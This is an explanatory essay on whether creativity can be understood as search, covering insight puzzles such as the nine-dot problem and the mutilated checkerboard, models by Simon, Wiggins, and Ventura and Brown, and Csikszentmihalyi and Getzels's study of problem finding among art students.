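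They then showed everyone the solution and, half an hour later, gave them the other version. Of the 69 people who had begun with three lines, 29 solved the four-line puzzle, a much higher rate than among those who had tried it first. Starting with the four-line puzzle didn't help people solve the three-line one. Ormerod and colleagues think that people who are stuck compare their failed attempts, notice a feature that differs between them, such as the length of the lines, and try varying it further. On this account, the three-line puzzle gives people more reason to do this. They acknowledge that being allowed three lines might instead help by making people see three rows of dots rather than a square.

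Ormerod and Ross, in *Modelling insight as a creative domain*, describe a program called PRODIGI that works this way. It follows the measure of progress until it gets stuck, then looks for features to vary in its earlier attempts. Ormerod and his collaborators report that its performance on the nine-dot problem is close to people's. Its programmers don't give it the solution, but they do give it a list of features to inspect, including line length, angle and direction. As with BACON, people do some of the work before the search begins.

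Kershaw and Ohlsson found that the nine-dot problem is also hard because people dislike turning a line where there is no dot. After practising such turns, 19 of 30 people solved a similar puzzle, compared with 11 of 30 without practice. The practice helped less with the nine-dot problem itself. In *The Fallacy of Single-Source Explanations*, Kershaw, Ohlsson and Coyne taught people to recognise the shape of the solution, told them they would need it, and told them to draw outside the dots and turn in empty space. Even so, only 40% solved the nine-dot problem.

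So knowing the supposed insight, that the lines can leave the square, isn't enough to solve the nine-dot problem. Ormerod and colleagues describe an earlier study of 40 people who said they had solved it before. Sixteen of them failed to solve it again in two 30-second attempts, though 13 of those 16 drew lines outside the square. Leaving the square makes the solution possible, but it also adds many useless lines to the problem space. Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich (2014), in *The dynamics of search, impasse, and representational change provide a coherent explanation*, therefore combine search with a change of representation. In their account, people first search a space that is too small, then see the problem differently, and then have to narrow down a space that has become too large. The nine-dot problem gives good evidence of search before and after the change, but it is less clear that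 the change itself is a search. Another puzzle, the mutilated checkerboard, raises that question more directly.

### Does a sudden answer rule out search?

Ormerod and Ross argue that psychologists have too often treated the "aha" feeling of insight as evidence of how someone solved a problem. They cite a 2018 study by Margaret Webb and colleagues in which people reported the strongest feelings of insight on anagrams, followed by problems that supposedly need no insight, and then classic insight puzzles. People can also have an aha feeling about a wrong answer.

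Brain scans don't settle the matter. Researchers have found that brain activity differs when people report insight, but if solutions are sorted by how people felt, the difference may reflect the feeling rather than how they reached the answer. *Tulving's (1989) Doctrine of Concordance Revisited* discusses a proposal by Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues that the aha feeling signals that an idea may be worth pursuing, while a separate process produces the idea.

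That process could be an unconscious search. There is evidence that people use information they haven't noticed. In *Effects of subliminal hints on insight problem solving*, Hattori, Sloman and Orita (2013) ran two experiments in which 509 people worked on the nine-dot problem and a puzzle about treating a tumour with radiation. Half the participants saw a one-minute film containing a hidden hint, which raised the success rate of those who did not recognise it. However, a hint may simply make one idea easier to think of. Unconscious search would also require people to generate possibilities and test them without noticing, and these experiments can't show that they did.

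A defender of the process claim therefore needs other evidence of a search when people don't report one, and can't just assume it was unconscious. *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians’ sudden insights* (2025) found possible evidence in how mathematicians behave at the blackboard. It tracked how they shifted their attention between the things they had written, and measured how predictable each shift was from the earlier ones. The shifts started becoming less predictable more than two minutes before a mathematician expressed a sudden insight, and became much more predictable again afterwards.

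These insights came from experts doing mathematics, and they were less sudden than they seemed. We would expect the rise in unpredictability if the mathematicians had used up the obvious connections and were trying less likely ones. But it also fits a theory that doesn't involve search. In *Honing Theory* (2016), the psychologist Liane Gabora suggests that insight may resemble a phase transition, such as water freezing. In her account, many small interactions between ideas bring the mind to a critical point, where one small change can reorganise a whole way of thinking. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know whether the mathematicians were considering and rejecting particular ideas, which we can't learn from their shifts of attention.

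### Searching memory for a word

The possibilities people consider and reject are easier to see when each one is a single word. The Remote Associates Test, which the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick published in 1962 as a measure of creativity, gives people three cue words and asks for a fourth that goes with all of them. For example, which word goes with "moon", "dew" and "comb"?

A solver might start from "comb" and think of "hair", then "brush", then "teeth". None of these goes with "moon" or "dew". The solver might then start again from "moon" and think of "cheese", then "blue". "Blue moon" is a familiar phrase, but "blue dew" and "blue comb" are not, so the solver rejects "blue". "Honey" works because it makes "honeymoon", "honeydew" and "honeycomb".

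Some theories of how people solve these problems emphasise automatic spreading activation rather than search, as Diaz, Nelson and colleagues explain. In spreading activation, each cue makes related words easier to think of. If three cues together could bring "honey" straight to mind, a solver wouldn't need to generate and reject other words.

In *Multiply-constrained semantic search in the Remote Associates Test*, Smith, Huber and Vul (2013) studied the guesses people make while working on a problem. They gave 71 students 25 problems, with two minutes for each, and asked them to type every word they considered. They left out 15 students who typed very few guesses. The rest solved 42% of the problems on average. The researchers measured how closely two words were related with a program that compares the contexts in which words appear in a large collection of texts.

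The guesses tended to cluster around one cue at a time. Smith and colleagues assigned each guess to the cue it was closest to, then compared neighbouring guesses. The average similarity was 0.25 for pairs assigned to the same cue and 0.14 for pairs assigned to different cues. The other two cues had little or no influence on each guess.

Each guess also influenced the next. Guesses were more alike the closer together they came in the sequence, even when the person had moved on to a different cue. People stayed with the same cue 42.8% of the time, barely more than the 40.6% expected by chance, so they weren't working through all their ideas about "comb" before turning to "moon".

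In earlier studies that recorded only final answers, the answers were usually related to all the cues. Smith and colleagues suggest that people generate words from one cue but test them against all three. This could also explain why people in one experiment, when asked to name a mythical being that rhymes with "ost", often said "ghost", though few would think of it from either clue alone. The rhyme may also bring "most" to mind, but people reject it before saying it. A poet who starts with a rhyme and then checks whether it makes sense is also using one constraint to generate words and another to test them.

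This is some of the best evidence for the process claim, because it shows many of the possibilities people rejected as well as the answer. But asking people to type every guess may encourage them to work by guessing. They also typed a word only about every nine seconds, so they may have considered others in between. Some answers could still have come to mind through spreading activation alone.

### How blind is the search?

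Smith and colleagues also tested whether people homed in on the answer, and found no sign that they did. In successful attempts, the last ten guesses did become more similar to the answer. But when people ran out of time, their guesses approached their last wrong word at about the same rate. Neighbouring guesses are always alike, so any sequence will appear to approach the word it ends on.

In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative ideas come about in much the same way as adaptations in evolution. The mind produces variations, selects those that pass some test, and retains them. He called this blind variation and selective retention. He used "blind" to mean that the thinker doesn't know beforehand which variations will succeed, but they need not be random. A radar beam that sweeps the sky in a fixed order is blind in this sense, because it goes everywhere regardless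 of where the aircraft are.

Blind variation is a kind of search with little or no guidance, while Newell and Simon thought people search mainly by using heuristics. Campbell answered that heuristics are themselves knowledge, which people or their ancestors first had to gain through blind trials. AlphaGo Zero, which built up its heuristics from random play, illustrates how this could happen.

Dean Keith Simonton, who has developed Campbell's theory since the 1980s, treats blindness as a matter of degree. In a version he published in 2013, the creativity of an idea is

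*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

Here *p* is the initial probability that the person would produce the idea, *u* is how useful it turns out to be, and *v* is how well the person already knew it would be useful. Each runs from 0 to 1. Suppose a poet needs a rhyme. An obvious word the poet knows will work might have *p* = 0.8, *u* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.9, which gives a creativity of about 0.02. An unlikely word that turns out to work equally well might have *p* = 0.1, *u* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.2, which gives about 0.65.

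The formula explains why a routine success doesn't seem creative, but it also makes blindness part of the definition of creativity, so we can't use it as evidence that creative people search blindly. If someone is certain beforehand that an idea will work, *v* is 1 and the idea's creativity is zero, however original it is. If a chemist derived Black's law of heat from the assumption that heat is conserved, and was sure of the law before measuring anything, the derivation would score zero. Anyone who finds that derivation creative has reason to reject the formula.

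The dispute extends to Picasso's sketches for *Guernica*. Simonton argued that they did not move steadily towards the finished painting, since Picasso tried ideas and later dropped them. Weisberg replied that the basic composition was already present in sketches from the first day, and that much of it came from Picasso's earlier pictures. Both observations can be true, because a search can wander within narrow limits. Smith and colleagues found the same combination on a much smaller scale. A guess such as "brush" is far from random, since it comes from "comb" or the previous guess, but the person guessing has little idea whether it is any closer to "honey".

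### From puzzles to long projects

Most of the experimental evidence comes from problems that people work on for two to ten minutes. The experimenter knows the answer, and the participants know that there is one. Holyoak had no such assurance while writing his poem. Metcalfe and Wiebe adopted the suggestion that small insight puzzles can serve as a model of scientific insight, but their experiments did not test it.

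Ormerod and Ross offer one link between the two. PRODIGI can also predict how people do on a puzzle in which they arrange the jacks, queens and kings from a pack of cards so that every row and column contains exactly one of each. The solution requires gaps in the arrangement, and Mendeleev similarly left gaps in the periodic table for undiscovered elements. The comparison is suggestive, but people solving the card puzzle know the rules the finished arrangement must satisfy, while Mendeleev had to work out how to arrange the elements and which of their properties mattered.

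Performance on short tests is also a poor guide to who will do creative work. *Cognitive Processes in Creativity* (Hayes, 1990) cites a review of 16 cognitive tests, none of which consistently correlated highly with creativity in real life. Studies of creative scientists found more consistently that they worked very hard. Simon told Hayes that he had worked about 100 hours a week for years on the research that won him a Nobel Prize. We would expect long hours if creative work involved a lot of searching, but they would also help someone learning a subject or waiting for a lucky observation.

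Written records can show how someone worked on a problem over months rather than minutes. In 1988, Deepak Kulkarni and Simon used a historian's study of Hans Krebs's laboratory notebooks to reconstruct how Krebs discovered the way the liver makes urea. They wrote a program, KEKADA, that followed up surprising results and chose experiments much as Krebs had. The notebooks are better evidence about scientific work than any puzzle, because they recorded failed experiments as well as successful ones. But Kulkarni and Simon knew what Krebs had done when they wrote the program's rules, so matching the notebooks is a weaker test than predicting what a scientist did before seeing that scientist's work.

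## Can search explain a change in how a problem is seen?

Before a solver can begin, something has to define the search space, meaning what counts as a state, a move and a solution. Some of the most admired creative acts seem to change that space. Schoenberg could have searched forever among pieces that return to their home key without finding atonal music. This is a serious objection to the reduction claim, that creativity is only search. Defenders reply that people also search for new ways of describing a problem. The mutilated checkerboard is a good test of that reply because it is easy to state but very hard to solve until the solver describes it differently.

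### Thirty-one dominoes

The philosopher Max Black posed the puzzle in 1946. An eight-by-eight checkerboard has two diagonally opposite corner squares cut off, leaving 62 squares. The problem is to determine whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the board.

Most people start by laying dominoes down. In this search, each state is a partly covered board, each move places a domino on two free neighbouring squares, and the goal is to cover every square. A four-by-four board with the same two corners missing is small enough to search completely by hand. The solver works along the rows from the top, covers the first bare square with a domino lying either across or down, and backs up when neither fits. This search reaches 13 dead ends without finding a covering, so none exists for the small board.

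The same method would settle the full-sized puzzle, but it would take a person far too long, because there are so many arrangements to try and each failure rules out very little. For comparison, an intact eight-by-eight board has 12,988,816 different coverings.

Adjacent squares on a checkerboard have different colours, so every domino covers one black square and one white one, and 31 dominoes must cover 31 of each. But opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 30 squares of one colour and 32 of the other. The dominoes therefore cannot cover the remaining squares, however they are arranged.

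This proof takes a few seconds, applies to a board of any even size, and doesn't involve any specific placement of dominoes. The solver now counts the squares of each kind instead of asking where the dominoes go, which is a change of representation.

### The least creative proof

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, proposed the puzzle in 1964 as a hard problem for programs that prove theorems. The obvious way to write it in logic is with statements about where the dominoes lie. Those statements can't express the colours of the squares, or even how many squares of a given kind there are.

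McCarthy (1999), in *Creative Solutions to Problems*, later used the mutilated checkerboard problem to define a creative solution as one that involves concepts missing from the statement of the problem and from the general knowledge surrounding it. The definition deliberately leaves out the solver and separates creativity from difficulty, though McCarthy thought the two usually go together. McCarthy counted colour as a missing concept, even though a checkerboard obviously has colours, because people at first take them to be irrelevant, just as it is irrelevant whether a particular board is black and white or green and off-white.

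McCarthy's lectures prompted an informal competition to find the least creative proof. Shmuel Winograd of IBM entered one that doesn't use colour. The top row has seven squares, and dominoes lying along it cover an even number of them, so an odd number of dominoes must stick down into the second row. That leaves an odd number of the second row's eight squares to cover, so an odd number of dominoes must stick down into the third row, and so on down the board. The number of vertical dominoes is the sum of these seven odd numbers, so it is odd. The same argument along the columns gives an odd number of horizontal dominoes. The total would then be even, but covering the board takes 31 dominoes.

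Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, counted diagonal by diagonal, starting next to a missing corner. Squares on the same diagonal never share a side, so each domino covers one square on each of two neighbouring diagonals.

| Squares on the diagonal | Covered from the diagonal before | Dominoes reaching the next diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 |
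| 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | 3 |

The next diagonal is the longest, with eight squares. Dominoes from each side cover three of them, so two are left uncovered.

McCarthy decided that both proofs were creative after all, since each needed an idea that isn't given in the puzzle. The only proofs he accepted as uncreative came from two computer programs, by Mark Stickel and Dan Pehoushek. The programs described the board with 256 yes-or-no variables, one for each direction in which a domino might extend from each square, and showed that no combination of answers works. Stickel's program took 5.3 seconds on a 1990s personal computer.

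So a search through placements can answer the question without any new concept if the board is small and the computer is fast. On larger boards, the work grows exponentially for provers that use only resolution, as the title of Alekhnovich (2004), *Mutilated chessboard problem is exponentially hard for resolution*, indicates. Many provers rely on resolution, a rule that derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A, or C". According to the encyclopedia article *Mutilated chessboard problem*, short proofs are possible if a prover using resolution can also add its own variables. An added variable works like a newly defined word, so on large boards a prover that can introduce new terms has an enormous advantage over one limited to the old ones.

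### Bread and butter

McCarthy set aside the question of how anyone comes to think of the colours. Gestalt psychologists had described insight as a moment when the parts of a problem suddenly fit together in a new way. In *AHA!*, the psychologist Craig Kaplan (1988) thought this description would stay vague without a closer analysis of the parts, and that Newell and Simon's theory of problem spaces had the rigour the description lacked. Two years later, Kaplan and Simon applied that theory to the checkerboard. According to *What makes an insight problem?*, such theories have generally made little progress with insight, but Kaplan and Simon's study is an exception.

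They gave people one of four boards. One was blank and one had ordinary alternating colours. On the other two, words alternated from square to square, either "black" and "pink" or "bread" and "butter". According to 1cademy's *Mutilated checkerboard problem experiment*, boards that emphasised the difference between squares made the problem easier. People with the bread-and-butter board solved it about twice as fast as people with the blank one and needed fewer hints from the experimenters, though they still needed some help. The other two groups fell in between.

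Kaplan and Simon explained insight as a search for a representation. People who make no progress placing dominoes start looking for another way to describe the board, and a useful heuristic is to notice what stays the same from one failure to the next. In this puzzle, whenever 30 dominoes fit, the two squares left over have the same colour. One of the dead ends on the four-by-four board leaves two bare squares in the bottom row with a covered square between them, so they have the same colour.

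This version of the search account is fairly specific. The states are descriptions of the board, a move is a shift of attention to a different feature, and the test is whether that feature explains the failures. The account also predicts that people will solve the puzzle sooner if the useful feature is easier to notice, and they did. But "bread" also brings "butter" to mind, and the pair may have suggested that each domino covers one of each. The solving times show that noticing the difference matters, but not whether people tried other features first and rejected them.

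Knowledge can help in the same way as labels. Merim Bilalić and colleagues gave the puzzle to chess players, who use the colours of squares all the time, since a bishop never leaves the colour it starts on. *Surprise! Why Insightful Solution Is Pleasurable* reports that the players solved it faster than other people, with more certainty but less surprise and pleasure. They had no advantage on a puzzle about coins, where knowing chess doesn't help. By McCarthy's definition, the colour proof may be less creative for a chess player, because colour is already part of the player's general knowledge.

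A solver who has found the right representation may still have a lot of searching to do. In a puzzle devised by the psychologist George Katona, sixteen matches form five equal squares, and the task is to move three matches to leave four equal squares. Four separate squares have sixteen sides, so no two squares in the solution can share a match. *Insight and Search in Katona's Five-Square Problem* reports an experiment with 168 people. A hint that narrowed the search and a hint that encouraged people to see the squares differently each had little effect alone, but together they raised the success rate.

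### Searching for new rules

Kaplan and Simon studied one puzzle. The computer scientist Geraint Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, set out to give Boden's whole theory a mathematical form. Wiggins's model has four main parts:

- *U*, the universe, which contains every possible idea, finished or unfinished.
- *R*, the rules for what is acceptable. The ideas in *U* that satisfy *R* make up the conceptual space.
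- *T*, a creator's way of moving from the ideas already considered to new ones.
- *E*, the evaluation, which picks out the ideas worth having.

Boden had not separated *R* from *T*. Wiggins illustrates the difference with an expert organist and a beginner who both have to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach. They have the same rules (*R*) but very different techniques (*T*). An idea can therefore be acceptable under *R* but out of reach for someone with a particular *T*, as Move 37 was for human players.

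A creator can change *T*, which improves one person's technique, or *R*, which changes what a whole field accepts. Wiggins uses Boden's example of August Kekulé. Chemists had thought only of chains of carbon atoms, but Kekulé proposed that those in benzene form a ring. This changed *R* but not *E*, since chemists could still judge the theory by whether it explained their data.

Wiggins then treats the change itself as a search. *R* and *T* are written in some language, so one can search through what can be written in that language.

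| Part of the model | Searching for ideas | Searching for rules |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | All possible ideas | Everything the language can express |
| What is acceptable | Ideas that satisfy *R* | Properly formed sets of rules |
| Way of moving | *T* | A method for changing *R* or *T* |
| Evaluation | *E* | Whether the new rules lead to a new idea that *E* favours |

The checkerboard fits this scheme. Suppose that *R* allows only proofs that go through placements, and that *E* gives high scores to proofs a person can check in a minute. Then no proof that *R* allows scores well on *E*, a condition Wiggins calls conceptual uninspiration. A solver who changes *R* to allow proofs that count squares of each kind can reach the colour proof, which does score well.

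A creator may also break the rules first and change them later. Wiggins suggests revising *R* to include an idea outside the conceptual space if *T* leads to it and it scores well under *E*. *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity* extends the model so that a creator who is surprised by something decides to explore that part of the space.

The model also implies that transformational creativity need not be more impressive than creativity within existing rules. A change of rules might admit only one new idea, and a dull one, while someone who keeps to the old rules might find something extraordinary that everyone else has missed. In *Creativity and artificial intelligence*, Boden accepts that the difference between tweaking a space and transforming it is partly a matter of judgement, though the difference is clearer when the space is well defined.

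### How many levels?

If changing the rules is a search, that search has rules as well. Wiggins asks what would happen if another level were added above it, but leaves the question for later work. *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (Lahikainen, Ady and Guckelsberger, 2024) notes that a creative system could have many such levels. This looks like an infinite regress, because if every change of rules requires a search at a higher level, and every level can itself change, we never reach what does the creating.

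The regress can stop, though, because a program can have a fixed method for changing its rules, and people may have ways of learning that they never revise. A third level isn't needed to express more sets of rules, since a general-purpose programming language can already express any rules a computer could follow. But that only guarantees that the right rules are somewhere in the space. If a set of rules takes 100 symbols from an alphabet of 30, there are more than 10^147 possible sets, and we still have to explain how anyone finds a good one.

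Some changes are easier to explain as search than others. Boden describes transformations that alter, drop or add a dimension of the space. Dropping a rule is comparatively easy to explain, because someone with twenty rules has only twenty to consider dropping. Gizzi, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *Creative Problem Solving in Artificially Intelligent Agents*, give the example of a robot that has to leave the lights off when it exits a room, but the lights stay off only while something holds down a switch. The robot knows how to move around and how to push a box onto an empty square, but it has to "somehow discover" that it can push the box onto the switch. A program that tried deleting conditions from its own actions would soon delete the requirement that the square be empty and find the answer.

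Adding a concept is much harder. A list of placements doesn't include the colours of the squares, so the solver can't arrive at colour by crossing something out, and there is no complete list of features to go through. Saying that the solver "somehow" finds the concept therefore leaves most of the problem unexplained.

A defender of the search account might make the space so large that it contains every possible change. Johnson, in *Search and notions of creativity*, points out that everything people create lies within the space of all physically possible actions, so in that sense even the most radical artist is only exploring. But Johnson doubts that anyone can meaningfully imagine searching such a space, and suggests that the comparison may stop being useful there. The comparison also no longer rules anything out, because developing a new style of painting and knocking over a pot of paint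 are both moves through the space of possible actions.

If the bread-and-butter board had been no easier than the blank one, that would have counted against Kaplan and Simon's explanation. Wiggins's model can't be tested in this way, because it offers a vocabulary for describing creative systems rather than a hypothesis about what people do. It shows how a change of rules can be described as a search, but we would need separate evidence that Schoenberg or Kekulé actually searched for new rules.

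### The Library of Babel

Dan Ventura and Daniel Brown (2024), in *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs*, object that the account fails for most creative work even when nobody changes the rules. Their argument is about density, the fraction of things in a space that are good.

They begin with three-letter words. Of the 17,576 (26³) possible three-letter strings, 1,340, or about 7.6%, are words in the Scrabble dictionary. Someone who picks strings at random has about a 91% chance of finding at least one word in thirty tries. Someone who goes through them in alphabetical order finds one even sooner, on the eighth try ("aah").

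Then they turn to Borges's Library of Babel, where each book has 410 pages of 40 lines, with 80 characters to a line. With 29 symbols to choose from, there are 29^1,312,000 books. Ventura and Brown estimate what share of them contain nothing but English words, in any order:

1. About one string of five letters in a thousand is a word.
2. A sentence has about 20 words, so the chance that all of them are real is about 10^−60.
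3. A book has room for about 10,933 sentences, which brings the chance down to 10^−655,980.

The estimate is rough, and it is generous because it requires neither grammar nor sense. By the same figures, the library still has more than 10^1,260,000 books made entirely of real words. Good books may therefore be plentiful too, but so thinly spread that nobody would ever find one by chance.

Ventura and Brown conclude that people and programs can't create by searching directly through finished works. Their argument against blind search is strong, but Newell and Simon never claimed that writers search blindly. They said that heuristics make most of the space irrelevant, and heuristics did this for AlphaGo too. The density argument does show that much of the explanation has to come from the heuristics. Ventura and Brown similarly suggest that the real creativity may lie in finding the search method.

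They propose that a creator should search for short programs that produce good works. The proposal relies on algorithmic information theory, which measures a thing's complexity by the length of the shortest program that generates it. A thing is trivial if a short program can produce it quickly, like a row of a million ones, and random if only a long program can produce it, like the record of a million coin tosses. Interesting things have short programs that take a long time to run. A table of perfect moves for checkers would be one example, because the rules are short but computing the table takes an enormous amount of work.

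There are far fewer short programs than long books, so the proposal does make the space smaller. But it has trouble with small works, because a short program can print a haiku or the colour proof at once just by containing it, which would make both trivial. Brown and Tiasa Mondol have discussed this as the problem of small objects. There is also no general procedure for deciding whether a work meets the standard, so the search has no test it can always run. And somebody still has to find a good way to search for programs. Ventura and Brown acknowledge that this is another creative task, which brings back the question of what guides the higher search.

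They also call language models a probable "creative dead-end" for two reasons. The models learn from existing works, which are no longer new. Training also teaches them to reproduce the patterns in those works, so what they write falls somewhere between the works they learned from.

The first reason is weak because it would also count against people, who learn from existing works too. The second is stronger. But a model trained to match human writing gives some probability to sentences nobody has written, and a search with a good test can pick out the valuable ones, as AlphaGo's search picked out Move 37. Language models have since helped mathematicians prove new results, which also counts against the verdict. Ventura and Brown could reply that these models no longer learn only by predicting text, since developers also train them on the results of their own attempts. That reply would defend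 a claim about one method of training, but not the prediction most readers would take from the phrase "dead end".

### New moves

*On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, by the mathematician Asvin G., defines a concept as anything that reshapes a search, and distinguishes two kinds. An implicit concept prunes the search by changing which of the available moves the solver tries first, without adding new ones. AlphaGo's policy network is a collection of implicit concepts, because it shifts attention among legal moves. An explicit concept gives the solver moves that weren't available before.

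The main example is the Königsberg bridge problem. The city had seven bridges connecting four areas of land, and people wondered whether they could take a walk that crossed every bridge exactly once. They tried one route after another, and each failure ruled out only that route.

In the 1730s Leonhard Euler counted the bridges at each area instead of tracing routes. A walker who passes through an area arrives by one bridge and leaves by another, so the walk uses up that area's bridges in pairs. Only the areas where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg, one area had five bridges and the other three had three each. Since all four numbers are odd, the walk is impossible. We now call the number of connections at a point its degree, and counting degrees was not a move available to people who thought only about routes.

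Asvin G. argues that no amount of pruning could have solved the problem, because no calculation about routes contains the answer. That is too strong for a single city, since seven bridges can be crossed in only 5,040 orders and a patient person could check them all, just as Stickel's program dealt with every placement on the checkerboard. The argument is much stronger for the general questions of whether such a walk exists in any given network and whether dominoes can cover a mutilated board of any given even size. Someone who checks cases one at a time will never finish, but counting degrees or colours settles them all.

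Asvin G. also suggests where the new moves come from. Mathematicians test special cases of a conjecture and become more or less confident in it depending on the results. When a construction keeps failing, an experienced mathematician looks for a feature that would explain why. This is close to the heuristic that Kaplan and Simon described, and it is the best answer so far to what guides a search for rules. Failures in the first space give clues about where to look in the second, so the second search needn't be blind. But the heuristic is only to look for an explanatory feature, and the solver still has to think of colour or degree.

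For machines, Asvin G. sketches three possible approaches and describes them as research programmes rather than working methods. The most specific is to look for a pattern that recurs in many proofs and give it a name. This can be described as a search in which the states are collections of definitions, a move names a repeated pattern, and one possible test is whether the proofs get shorter. Asvin G. doubts that current systems can yet create a concept while working on a single problem, since a language model's network doesn't change as it reasons. That reason isn't convincing, because a language model can write a definition in its reasoning and use it straight away, as a mathematician can on paper.

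A harder problem is that a test based on shorter proofs would miss much of what makes a concept valuable. Once mathematicians had the idea of a graph, a set of points with lines joining some of them, they could ask questions that made no sense in terms of bridges and riverbanks. For any connected graph drawn on a sphere without lines crossing, the number of points minus the number of lines plus the number of regions is always 2. For example, the corners, edges and faces of a cube give 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. On a ring-shaped surface, a graph that divides it into simple patches gives 0, so counting can reveal what kind of surface the graph is on. Euler could see immediately that his method settled the question about the walk, but he couldn't have known that graphs would later help Google rank web pages.

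## Who chooses the problem and decides what counts as success?

Graphs were valuable largely because they gave mathematicians new questions to ask. AlphaGo's developers chose its problem, the game of Go, and its measure of success, winning. Critics of the problem-solving account object that human creators often have to choose both themselves. A novelist has to decide what to write about and work out, sometimes halfway through, what would make the book good. If search can begin only after someone has made these choices, then the reduction claim, that creativity is search and nothing else, leaves out a large part of creative work.

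Problem finding means noticing or formulating a question worth answering. Albert Einstein and Leopold Infeld wrote in 1938 that formulating a problem "is often more essential than its solution", which may take only mathematical or experimental skill.

But creators don't always choose their problems. In *The Systems Model of Creativity*, the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi (2014) lists eight of the most admired works of the early Renaissance in Florence, all commissioned by a rich family, a guild or the city government. The city had general plans for its cathedral dome by 1367, and a committee held several competitions before it found architects who could meet its requirements. Filippo Brunelleschi, who began building the dome in 1420, didn't choose the problem he solved. So creative achievement doesn't always require finding the problem, but the objection requires only that finding the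 problem is sometimes the creative part.

### Drawing from twenty-seven objects

Csikszentmihalyi and Jacob Getzels tested whether artists who put more effort into finding a problem make more original work. They placed problems on a scale. At one end, a person knows the question, the method and what a good answer would be. At the other, the person has to discover all three.

In the 1960s, 31 male students in their last two years at a leading American art school came one at a time to a studio with 27 objects on a table. The objects included a bunch of grapes, a velvet hat, an antique book and a polished gearshift. Each student arranged whichever objects he liked on a second table, then drew them until he thought the drawing was finished. An observer took notes and photographs.

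Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels scored three things before a student began to draw: how many objects he handled, how rarely other students chose the objects he picked, and how closely he explored them. For exploration, a student got 1 for only carrying objects across, 2 for feeling their weight or texture, 3 for experimenting with them, such as by looking through a prism, and 5 for both feeling and experimenting. The combined score started at 1 and gained a point for each measure on which the student was above the group's median, up to a maximum of 4.

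They also scored three things during the drawing: how late the final composition appeared, whether the student changed his materials or rearranged the objects, and how far the drawing departed from the arrangement in front of him. Five artists and critics, who didn't know whose drawings they were, then rated each drawing for originality, craftsmanship and overall value. The table gives the correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

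| What the student did | Originality | Overall value | Craftsmanship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handled more objects | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Chose rarer objects | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Explored objects more closely | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Combined score before drawing | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Settled the composition later | 0.08 | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| Changed materials or objects | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
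| Departed from the arrangement | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Combined score during drawing | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.12 |

Students who explored more before drawing made drawings that the judges found more original, but not reliably better crafted. The correlation between exploration and originality was 0.54, so exploration scores account for about 29% of the variation in originality ratings. With only 31 students, this estimate is rough, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.23 to 0.75. The judges agreed only weakly with one another, although their combined ratings were more reliable than any one judge's.

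One of the measures may be partly circular, because the judges rated all 31 drawings and a drawing of an object few others had chosen would have looked original for that reason alone. This doesn't explain the higher correlation for close exploration, since a student could explore a bunch of grapes as thoroughly as a prism. Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels warned against concluding that touching many objects causes originality. They had also expected students who left the composition open for longer to do more original work, but found almost no relationship.

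The study is good evidence that what artists do before they start drawing matters, but it doesn't clearly count against the search account. A student who picks things up, tries them together and puts some back is generating possibilities and rejecting them. The states are arrangements of objects, and each move adds, turns or removes an object. The observer couldn't record the test each student applied. Nobody had told the students what makes an arrangement worth drawing, so each had to decide for himself.

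The students didn't have complete freedom either, because the experimenters chose the objects and asked for a still life. Most of them said this made little difference, and 23 of the 31 described the conditions as close to how they usually worked.

### What became of the students

Five years after graduation, the researchers traced 27 of the students and asked about gallery shows, sales and careers. Sawyer writes in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity* that those who had put more effort into finding a problem were far more successful. Of the 11 who had put in the least, eight had left art altogether. *Problem finding in art* reports that about half of all the students had stopped making art. If so, only about a third of the others had left. But the groups were so small that two or three different career decisions would have removed much of the gap.

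edCircuit, an education website, says that the researchers measured success again eleven years after an earlier follow-up, some eighteen years after the experiment, and that the problem finders were still the most successful. Csikszentmihalyi's own later summary of the project emphasises something else. Twenty years on, the researchers contacted 64 of the 281 students in the wider project. The few who had achieved some success were more sociable, practical and career-driven than their classmates. One of them said it was naive to expect to make it "unless you are a social beast". Many students whom the teachers had thought very original disappeared from the art world because they lacked a talent for promoting themselves.

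Both findings can be true. *Finding the Muse* (1994) says that problem finders seemed to gain the most recognition when they entered the art world, but that within a few years it already helped to be gregarious and able to withstand that world's pressures. Recognition is therefore an imperfect measure of creativity, and watching someone work with 27 objects for an hour or so can't tell us much about why they have a career. An ambitious student might have explored the objects more thoroughly and also worked harder to find a dealer. *Problem finding in art* mentions a replication with middle-school writers, so the original result is less likely to be a fluke, but this kind of replication can't separate problem finding from motivation.

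### A surprise in Milwaukee

In the 1980s Csikszentmihalyi and Simon argued in print over whether finding a problem differs from solving one. Csikszentmihalyi had written that the "unique property of scientific discovery is problem finding, not problem solving", and that computer models of discovery leave out curiosity and motivation. Simon replied in 1988, accusing him of glorifying unreason. Csikszentmihalyi answered in "Solving a Problem Is Not Finding a New One". He accepted that creative people solve problems, but rejected Simon's view that creativity, including the discovery of new problems, is nothing but "problem solving of a normal kind".

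His main target was BACON, the program that found Kepler's third law. Its programmers had chosen data they knew contained a regularity and had given the program the means to describe it. He argued that a reasonably bright high-school student with the same help could also find the law, and nobody would call the student creative. To approach creativity, a program would have to develop its own heuristics, connect very different fields and rank problems by interest and importance. It should also be able to refuse a problem, or "pull its plug if it feels like it".

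AlphaGo Zero has since met the first of these conditions, because it built up its own heuristics from random play. It didn't rank problems, since it had only one. The ability to refuse is a less convincing test of creativity, because a sculptor who can't afford to turn down a commission may still do creative work.

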